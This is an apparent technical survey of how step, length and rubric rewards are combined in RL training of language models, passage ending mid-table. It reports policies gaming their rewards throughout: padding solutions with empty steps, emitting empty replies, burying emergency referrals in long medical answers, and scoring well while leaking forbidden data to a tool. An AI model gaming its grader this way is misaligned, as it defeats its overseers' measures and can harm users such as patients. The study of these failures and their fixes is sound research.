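A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Pan and colleagues write the usual training objective as the expected sum of these step scores. Even if each score lies between 0 and 1, the sum has no limit, because the policy decides how many steps to write. A ten-step solution can earn at most 10 points, but a thousand-step solution can earn up to 1,000. Bounding each step's score doesn't stop the policy from repeating steps for more reward, much as the Atari agents kept collecting the same small bonus.

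The way developers label the training data makes this worse. Human annotators can mark each step as right or wrong, but many developers instead have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and check whether it reaches the correct answer. An empty step makes the problem no harder to solve, so this method tends to label it correct. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that labels made this way are often worse than human ones.

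### Solutions padded with empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on mathematics problems. They automatically labeled a step correct if any of eight continuations reached the right answer. The reward was 5 points for a correct final answer plus the process score of each step, so six steps scored at 0.9 added 5.4 points, more than solving the problem did.

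Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. Training on final answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the process scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one epoch and fell further in later epochs. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. It then added steps of a single word or an emoji, and the solution reached a total return of 146.

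The process reward model gave some late steps low scores, such as 0.12 for "Step ready". But even 0.12 is positive, so the step still added to the total. A more accurate critic would have slowed the padding without removing the incentive to pad. An outcome reward model did not cause the same harm, and accuracy stayed at 30.6%.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes similar padding when a critic gives each sentence +1 if it is faithful to a source text and −1 if it isn't. The policy wrote correct sentences that added no information. If these scores were simply added up, one faithful sentence would also cancel out one fabricated sentence, however serious the fabrication. The paper's remedy is to compare each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalise it if it adds nothing new.

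### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the step scores. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$\tilde r_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

Clip applies a hinge penalty to steps that score below $\eta$ and gives steps that score above it zero reward. Each filler step therefore either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

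The second change, Delta, replaces each score with its difference from the next one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$\tilde r_k = r_k - r_{k+1}\ \text{ for } k<K-1, \qquad \tilde r_{K-1}=r_{K-1}, \qquad \tilde r_K = 0.$$

The last step gets no process reward because the check on the final answer already covers it. When training adds up the differences, every score except the first cancels:

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1} = r_1.$$

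The total is at most 1, whatever the number of steps.

The table compares several ways of combining step scores, using a solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. It also shows the results when 20 filler steps are inserted before the last step. The critic gives each filler step either 0.95, which is too high, or 0.15, which reflects its poor quality.

| Rule | Original | With filler at 0.95 | With filler at 0.15 |
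|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2 | 22.2 | 6.2 |
| Sum minus 0.2 per step | 2.4 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Clip with $\eta=0.7$ | −0.1 | −0.1 | −11.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.94 | −1.97 | −38.9 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The log-probability rule, from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets each step's reward to the logarithm of its probability of being correct. These rewards are never positive, so padding a solution can't raise its total. Every step with a probability below 1 lowers the total, which favours short solutions. Twenty steps that are each 95% likely to be correct total −1.03, while five steps at 90% total −0.53.

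Gao and colleagues compared their changes on the same model. Greedy accuracy is measured by always choosing the most likely next token, and sampled accuracy by drawing tokens at random according to the policy's probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With raw process scores, epoch 1 | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
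| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Both changes prevented the collapse, but the process scores then added little. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with scoring final answers alone. Sampled accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

One reason to combine Clip with Delta is that Delta alone still gives more credit for writing another high-scoring step than for finishing. Training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, this sum is the step's score $r_k$ plus the final-answer reward for any step before the last, but only the final-answer reward for the last step. Applying Clip first removes the extra credit by making every score zero or negative.

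Because a process score can't fall below zero, Clip also limits the penalty for one step to $\eta$. A policy can therefore lower its penalty by packing several errors into one step, as it can under any per-event cap.

### Why length penalties and averages failed

Gao and colleagues also tested subtracting a fixed penalty for each step and dividing the score by the number of steps. They took a correct solution and added nonsense steps, repeated a middle step or repeated the last sentence. With the fixed penalty, solutions with added or repeated steps still scored far above the original. With enough copies of the last sentence, the repetitive version scored higher than the original under both methods.

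A fixed penalty of 0.2 per step deters only steps that score below 0.2. A filler step that scores 0.95 still adds 0.75 to the total, and a penalty large enough to stop it would also give most useful steps a negative net score. Averaging the step scores bounds the total, but any step that scores above the current average raises it, so a policy can reduce the effect of a mistake by adding easy steps. Standardising the process scores only delayed the collapse, with greedy accuracy falling from 29.7% after two epochs to 12.4% after five.

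*ScalePRM* (2025) observed dilution during RL. When the reward included the average step score, models split simple operations into many sub-steps to increase the share of correct ones. Dividing the reward by the number of steps instead led models to put the entire solution into one step, because a single correct step gives a perfect score. *rePIRL* (2026) nevertheless uses averages to reduce reward hacking when training its process reward model.

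A designer can also penalise repetition directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a process reward that subtracts 0.3 if a solution repeats early steps without reaching the right answer and 0.5 if it lacks a properly formatted final answer. The total can't go below zero. The repetition penalty brings a looping solution with 0.3 points of partial credit down to zero, so leaving out the final answer doesn't lower its score further.

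### Letting the worst step set the value

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score, and every later step a return of zero. In practice they multiply each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i, \qquad T=0.1.$$

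For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, nearly all the weight falls on −0.5. The existing training code can then add up the transformed scores, and the total stays close to the minimum.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with a process reward model built from human step labels. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The policy had learned to write high-scoring planning steps without solving the problem. When the minimum step score was used instead, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on exact answer checks. On one of the benchmarks, training with the minimum also matched the accuracy of training on answer checks in about 30% as many steps.

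Adding a step can't raise the minimum step score, but leaving one out can. At training step 270, the policy began to give empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The process reward model reads from left to right, so the high score it gave such an opening couldn't reflect that nothing followed. This happened in every experiment that relied on process scores alone. Another version, which compared each response with the average step score of the others, led the policy to write a single, extremely long step.

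Cheng and colleagues then supplied correct answers for 10% of the training problems, which kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four, the average was 46.0% with the added answers and 45.4% without them. Even with exact checks, a run with doubled process rewards collapsed within five updates because of long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer.

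Taking the minimum step score also means that once a solution contains one mistake, milder mistakes add no penalty. This may do little harm in a mathematical proof, where later steps often depend on the first serious error. But if each step were a separate action that could do its own harm, a policy that took one bad action would receive no penalty for any milder ones.

### When the policy controls where steps begin

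Process scores need a rule for dividing a response into steps, and training can change how the policy uses it. Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, had an AI judge compare partial solutions with a reference solution that the policy couldn't see. If $s_t$ is the judge's score after step $t$ of $T$, the advantages are

$$A_1 = s_1-s_T, \qquad A_t = s_t-s_{t-1}\ \text{ for } t>1.$$

The step-by-step scores add up to zero for every response, so adding steps can't increase the total. Each later step gets a positive advantage only if it improves the judge's score.

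Training also gave zero reward to any response over 16,384 tokens. The program started a new step at each "###" marker, which the untrained model used in 98.3% of its responses. After training, many responses contained only one marker or none. By the formula, a response with a single step has an advantage of $s_1-s_1=0$, whatever score the judge gives it.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the length limit, because step counts stayed much more varied in a run without it. That run used a different version of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the limit's effect. Despite the collapse, the policy solved 63.4% of the AIME 2026 competition problems after a second stage of RL on final answers, compared with 58.8% for a model trained on final answers in both stages.

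### Clipped progress rewards for agents

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, applied step rewards to agents that act over many turns. A language model reads each completed episode and marks which requirements the agent has met, broken or repaired. In a household task, for instance, the agent must find an object, pick it up and put it in the right place. A formula turns these marks into a progress score $\Phi$ between 0 and 1, and each step earns the change in progress, clipped at $\kappa$:

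$$\tilde r_t = \min\big(\kappa,\ \max(-\kappa,\ \Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})\big).$$

When $\kappa=1$ and no clip binds, the rewards add up to the final progress score, so breaking something and repairing it gains nothing. This is no longer true with $\kappa=0.3$, the default in most of the runs. Suppose an agent has met three requirements, each dependent on the one before, and then breaks the first. The formula discounts the other two, so progress falls from 1 to 0.17. Repairing the first requirement raises progress to 0.67, and verifying it again raises progress to 1.

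| Step | Change in progress | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Break the first requirement | −0.83 | −0.3 |
| Repair it | +0.50 | +0.3 |
| Verify it again | +0.33 | +0.3 |
| Total | 0 | +0.3 |

Clipping reduces one large loss by more than it reduces two smaller recoveries, so the agent gains 0.3 points for returning to where it started.

Chen and colleagues checked whether policies learned to exploit this. Of the 57,600 episodes from three training runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household, 1.2% to 1.5% contained a cycle of breaking and repairing. Rewards above the true change in progress made up 1.1% to 1.4% of all positive credit, with no upward trend. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added. The runs lasted only 150 steps, so they can't rule out exploitation in longer training.

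Clipping had a larger measured effect in WebShop, a simulated online shop where one action can change progress on many requirements at once. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters bought the right product in 63.0% of tasks with $\kappa=0.3$ and 67.7% with $\kappa=1$. A run without progress rewards reached 65.9%, so the tighter clip was worse than no progress rewards in this test.

Removing the negative rewards led to padding again. In an earlier ALFWorld experiment that rewarded progress but never penalised setbacks, the number of rewarded events per episode rose from 8.6 to 17.3 while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. Training with penalties alone left the success rate near 3%.

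A bounded total also doesn't ensure the agent finishes. In a question-answering task with a search tool, a policy trained on progress rewards kept most of its credit by continuing to search. From step 330 it made three searches for every validation question and answered none correctly. The fix was to add a reward for giving an answer and a penalty for never giving one. Accuracy on separate test questions then reached 41.6%, compared with 39.5% without progress rewards.

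### Length penalties as a price per token

Length penalties apply the same arithmetic to tokens. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, and let $P(L)$ be the penalty for an answer of $L$ tokens. A long correct answer beats a short wrong one only if

$$P(L_{\text{correct}}) - P(L_{\text{wrong}}) < 1.$$

With a linear penalty of 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one until it is 10,000 tokens longer. If the penalty is capped below 1 point, the correct answer always scores higher. A cap is useful here because the designer wants correctness to outweigh any amount of extra length.

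The table compares four penalties. The hinge subtracts 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens beyond 4,000. The cutoff gives zero reward to any answer over 8,000 tokens. The sigmoid penalty is $0.5\,\sigma\big((L-8{,}000)/2{,}000\big)$, so it never reaches 0.5.

| Penalty | Correct, 4,000 tokens | Correct, 12,000 | Correct, 20,000 | Wrong, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | −0.20 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
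| Hinge | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Cutoff | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Only the sigmoid penalty keeps the score of every correct answer above that of the wrong one. But it hardly discourages extreme length, since going from 12,000 to 20,000 tokens adds 0.06 to the penalty.

The cutoff also causes a problem on hard questions. *DLER* (2025) found many prompts on which all 16 sampled responses earned zero, some because they exceeded the length limit. Such groups give no useful signal, so training concentrated on easy prompts. In one run, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives overlong outputs −1 instead of zero, which ranks them below wrong answers, because about 10% of the model's outputs were abnormally long and repetitive.

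Even a capped penalty can teach a policy to give up, because the policy has to commit to a long attempt before its outcome is determined. Suppose a quick guess of 1,000 tokens is right 5% of the time and an attempt of 12,000 tokens is right 20% of the time. Under the sigmoid penalty, the guess scores 0.04 on average and the long attempt scores −0.24. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the long attempt scores higher, averaging 0.11 against 0.05 for the guess.

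Several methods therefore adjust the reward for length only when the answer is correct. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared this with adjusting the reward for all answers and found that adjusting it only for correct ones gave higher accuracy and shorter outputs. When wrong answers could also earn the length reward, short wrong answers and long correct ones received similar rewards.

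Penalizing length only in correct answers doesn't remove the conflict between length and accuracy. With the sigmoid penalty, a policy that is right 80% of the time with 12,000-token answers earns 0.45 on average. If it cuts its answers to 4,000 tokens and its accuracy falls to 50%, it earns 0.47. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) found that its penalty could shorten reasoning and reduce accuracy even though it applied only to correct answers. *Think Right* (2025) saw both length and accuracy drop sharply when it simply favoured shorter responses, and it adopted a sigmoid to soften the penalty for slightly longer ones.

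Under GRPO, when every answer in a group is correct, even a tiny length penalty has as much effect as a large one, because the answers' rewards then differ only by length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) applies a length reward with upper and lower limits, and only to problems the model already solves reliably. Responses became much shorter while accuracy stayed close to its original level.

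Dropping the penalty altogether is risky when the reward favours longer outputs. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) rewarded models for ranked lists of answers, and some lists grew past 100 items, so the paper added a linear penalty on list length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses grew without limit when the researchers removed the length penalty but kept the process reward. When they rewarded only the final answer, responses shrank to almost nothing.

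## Trading one criterion against another in rubric rewards

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing a story, have no answer that a program can check. Developers often score responses to these tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one, and add up the results. Because the list is fixed, a policy can't keep raising its total by writing more, as it could with step scores. But it can still make up for a failure on one criterion with points from others, which is called compensation.

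### A fixed price for each failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training, gives the usual formula. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is negative for behaviour to avoid. The judge returns $s_i=1$ if the criterion describes the response and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

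While the reward is above zero, failing a criterion lowers it by a fixed amount, the criterion's weight divided by the total positive weight. In a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, a response that omits the advice to call an ambulance loses a thirtieth of a point, and it can make up the loss by including a reminder to drink water.

The upper limit never has an effect, because the weighted sum can't exceed the total positive weight. The lower limit does, because further violations don't reduce the reward once the sum has reached zero. In the table below, the positive criteria are worth 10 points in total, a minor violation subtracts 4 and a serious one subtracts 6. The last column shows a veto, under which any violation cancels the whole reward.

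| Response | Unclipped sum | Clipped sum | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, no violation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 points, minor violation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 points, both violations | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points, minor violation | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points, both violations | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Under the clipped sum, the second response makes up for its violation with 4 extra points and ties with the clean one. The fourth response has already lost all its credit, so adding the serious violation doesn't lower its score. The clip caps the total penalty at the credit a response has earned, so violations can lower a policy's score least on the prompts it handles worst.

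### Higher coverage, worse medical advice

The study trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small Alibaba models, on medical questions using GRPO without a KL penalty. Almost all the criteria in the medical rubrics were positive, so the floor at zero can have had little effect on the results.

The researchers graded the policies in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

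On Qwen3-4B, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. On Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers repeated the 4B runs, saving more checkpoints, and found that appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

The trained 4B policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained model. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", a policy trained this way wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of these criteria requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

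An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers. On HealthBench's test of graders, it agreed with physicians' labels nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). A judge from another company, GPT-5.6-luna, gave lower scores but ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order. Both judges also compared medical answers without seeing a rubric. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them 94% of the time.

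### Measuring the price of a failure before training

Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how each edit changed the reward. The table gives the changes in hundredths of a point. With "grouped criteria", the judge gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. ProRubric, the study's own method, also rewrites the groups.

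| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key recommendation changed the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase did. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one extra item gains 0.064 in reward, so the extra item more than compensates for the missing advice. The needless test is a different problem because no criterion forbade it, so the policy had no loss to offset.

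Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 0.227, about three times as much as naming an item. A policy could therefore gain more by adding such material than by mentioning items without substance.

Training with the weighted sum didn't always make the policy worse, and its effect varied by subject. On a separate appropriateness test that used the same four criteria for every subject, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative writing. Naming an item had raised the reward most in medicine, where scores fell most. But unrequested material also raised the reward in writing, by 0.189, and the researchers leave open why writing scores still improved. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy when they compared whole answers without a rubric.

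### Making criteria hold together

ProRubric uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. In medicine these might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. The model rewrites each group $k$ as a short paragraph, ending with a condition that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. In simplified form, the reward is

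$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of their weights. The term $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids the behaviour in a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

Meeting a criterion now adds to the reward only when the rest of its group is also met. If a group has four criteria and the other three are each met half the time, independently of each other, then meeting the fourth adds an eighth of the group's weight on average, so a policy gains almost nothing from meeting one easy criterion in isolation. Once a group has failed, failing another of its criteria doesn't lower the reward further, which may be why deleting the key recommendation lowered ProRubric's reward by only 0.022.

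The researchers compared many versions of the reward on Qwen3-4B. All the trained rows below are averages of three runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
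| Weighted sum, KL weight 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Grouped criteria, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, KL weight 0.01 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, without reducing coverage. The untrained model still scored 17 points higher on appropriateness. When the two judges compared answers without a rubric, they disagreed about whether ProRubric's policy was better than the untrained model.

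Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as requiring every criterion in the group to hold, and so did asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give a single score from 1 to 10. The strict requirement therefore doesn't seem to be what helped. In all three methods, no criterion is scored and added on its own.

Length alone doesn't explain the collapse either. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point. ProRubric's answers were longer than these but scored almost 10 points higher. They were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because ProRubric adds up the groups' scores, so extra material can earn credit in another group.

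Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving needless tests a negative weight had no benefit, probably because the judge was lenient. On the physician criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in 27.5% of cases before training and about 45% afterwards. Raising the weight on the key advice doesn't help if the judge gives credit for it even when the answer buries it.

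When training used the weighted sum, a strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but the researchers say it did so only by stopping learning. That is nearly right, since coverage ended just 1.8 points above the untrained model's. ProRubric with a weaker KL penalty reached nearly the same appropriateness and kept 3.9 points of the coverage gain, so the two remedies work better together.

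In medicine, the best policy came from supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring example responses, without any reward. This raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points. The result still shows that the rubrics were compatible with good medical answers, and that the harm arose when the policy optimised their sum.

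Missing criteria also contributed. Mahmoud and colleagues had reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and attributed it to rubrics that omitted important failures. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a single criterion about answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the asker raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. This criterion covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria, so some improvement was expected. Still, adding it recovered almost as much appropriateness as regrouping did, and doing both recovered more than either alone.

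### A charge of half a point per behaviour

Rubric scores are bounded, so points for trivia can only add up to a fixed total. With an unbounded preference score, a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed charge for bad behaviour. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested such a charge. In their method, Dynalize, the reward at training step $t$ is

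$$R_t = r_{\mathrm{RM}} - 0.5\sum_{j\in B_t} h_j,$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the preference score, $B_t$ is the current list of penalised behaviours and $h_j$ is 1 if an AI judge finds behaviour $j$ in the response.

The list of penalties changes during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and proposes new penalties. The system adds at most one penalty per round and drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it. Baldo and colleagues subtract the penalties from the preference score, so each detected behaviour lowers the score by half a point.

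They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. MindEval grades counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing grades stories from 0 to 100. In the table, "late" means the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Writing, best | Writing, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
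| Preference score only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties raised the policy's peak as well as keeping the policy near it, while the sigmoid in Fu and colleagues' experiments mostly just kept a policy near its peak. Ratings of the same counselling conversations by two other AI judges showed the same pattern.

Without penalties, a few habits spread to most responses. About 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. More than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 behaviours that Dynalize had identified, with an average of more than four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two.

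Some common behaviours, such as asking several questions at once and opening with filler phrases, became rarer but never disappeared, and their penalties stayed on the list until the end of training. This may be because the penalty was bounded at half a point, and in certain replies these behaviours still raised the preference score by more than that, so the policy got a higher total reward by keeping them.

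The overall scores give some reason to doubt it. In counselling, the late preference score averaged 1.00 without penalties and 0.92 with them, while the penalised policy showed over two fewer flagged behaviours per reply. The policy therefore lost less than 0.04 points for each behaviour it dropped, far below the penalty of 0.5. The comparison is rough, because the policy may have regained some score in other ways, and the remaining behaviours may have been the most valuable ones.

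The remaining flagged behaviours have other plausible explanations. Some of the definitions are broad, so the judge may flag harmless replies. Also, as a behaviour becomes rarer, fewer sampled responses contain it, so training reduces it more slowly. Baldo and colleagues used only one penalty weight, so their results can't separate these explanations. Doubling the weight would help distinguish them, because it should reduce behaviours that the policy keeps for their gains but wouldn't correct the judge's false alarms.

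The penalty is also capped, because the judge records only whether a behaviour occurs, not how often. A reply with five stacked questions receives the same penalty as one with two. In a multi-turn version, the reward averaged the preference scores of up to four replies but penalised each behaviour only once per conversation. Suppose a habit adds 0.8 points to the score of any reply that contains it, and the penalty is 0.5 points. Using the habit in one reply of four raises the average by 0.2, for a net loss of 0.3, while using it in all four raises the average by 0.8, for a net gain of 0.3. Dynalize still did better than the preference score alone in this setting, but Baldo and colleagues did not test whether the policy learned to repeat habits throughout a conversation.

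They also tried to correct the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 preference pairs that marked responses with the discovered behaviours as worse. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test data. A policy trained on it again improved at first and then declined, mostly because of different behaviours.

### Cancelling the reward for one violation

A veto prevents compensation by multiplying the rubric score by zero when a response breaks a constraint. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use

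$$R_{\mathrm{veto}} = R\prod_{j\in V}s_j,$$

where $R$ is the share of criteria the response meets, $V$ is the set of constraints and $s_j$ is 0 if the response breaks constraint $j$. Suppose a rubric has nine ordinary criteria and one constraint. If all ten count equally, a response that breaks the constraint and meets everything else scores 0.9, which beats an honest response that meets seven criteria and the constraint. With a veto, the first response scores 0.

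Li and colleagues add constraints during training. For each prompt, an AI judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the policy has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a constraint. In one case, the task was to write a sports broadcast script, and the rubric's only criterion was that the output be a script. The policy returned Python code, so the judge added a constraint ruling out programming scripts.

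A test on Qwen2.5-7B-Base compared enforcing the constraints as a veto with treating them as ordinary criteria in the average. It also included a version of the veto in which the judge did not see a reference answer. All three benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions, and higher scores are better.

| Reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
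| Added constraints, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Added constraints, veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Veto, judge without reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto did better than averaging on all three benchmarks, which supports the view that the policy had been offsetting violations with high scores on other criteria. But the result depended on the judge's reliability. Human reviewers agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions when it saw a reference answer and with 67% when it didn't. When the judge had no reference answer, the policy did worse than with the original rubric on two of the three benchmarks. Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies the harm from a wrong constraint.

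A gate can instead apply only to the most important criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, mark some criteria as essential and multiply the weighted sum by

$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any essential criterion scores below } 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if two or more score at least } 0.5 \text{ but below } 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

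Extra detail can therefore improve a sound answer but can't make up for getting an essential point wrong. However, the method first rescales each criterion's scores within the group of sampled responses. If the group scores between 0.92 and 0.99 on an essential criterion, all above the method's threshold, rescaling stretches that range to 0.5–1. A response that originally scored 0.95 then counts as only partly correct, and if the same happens on a second essential criterion, it loses its whole reward.

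Yu and colleagues trained a model that answers questions about images. Its average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2 with their method, depending on the training data, and to between 76.4 and 77.4 with training that checked only the final answer. Their method also uses programs to check many criteria, so these gains don't show how much the gate contributed.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores a tool-using agent's tool choice, arguments (the inputs it gives to its tools), final response and helpfulness, each from −1 to 1. Breaking a non-negotiable rule gives the affected dimension a penalty score but does not veto the whole reward, which is still a weighted average of the four scores.

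An agent can therefore compensate for a serious violation. For legitimate but sensitive tasks, the weights are 2.5 for tool choice, 2.0 for arguments, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness. If the penalty score is −1, an agent that passes forbidden data to a tool but does everything else perfectly gets

$$\frac{2.5-2.0+1.5+2.5}{8.5} = 0.53.$$

An agent that stays safe but is as unhelpful as possible gets 0.41. Training would favour the first agent, even though it broke a rule meant to be non-negotiable.

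Loye and colleagues nevertheless report large safety gains. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four agent-safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy in calling tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. They compared the rubric with a reward that multiplies a few yes/no checks, so any failure gives zero. That reward lowered risk only to 24.2%. On GLM-4.7-Flash, it led to repetitive text or a failure to call tools in all three training runs. The rubric also checks many more aspects of behaviour, so the difference can't be attributed to averaging instead of multiplying alone.

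### What gates discard

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the drawbacks of gates. It maps which criteria depend on others. For example, credit for using evidence well should depend on whether the facts are right. It then compares three ways of handling a criterion whose prerequisite fails: ignoring the dependency, removing all the credit (a hard gate) or reducing the credit (a soft gate).

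Their soft gate, GEAR, adjusts the judge's score $p_i$ for criterion $i$ according to the adjusted scores $\hat q_j$ of its prerequisites:

$$\hat q_i = p_i\prod_j\big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big).$$

The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if prerequisite $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies. Suppose the judge scores evidence use at 0.9 and factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite, at 0.4. Evidence use then counts as 0.9 in the weighted sum, 0.47 under GEAR and zero under a hard gate with a threshold of 0.5.

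| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
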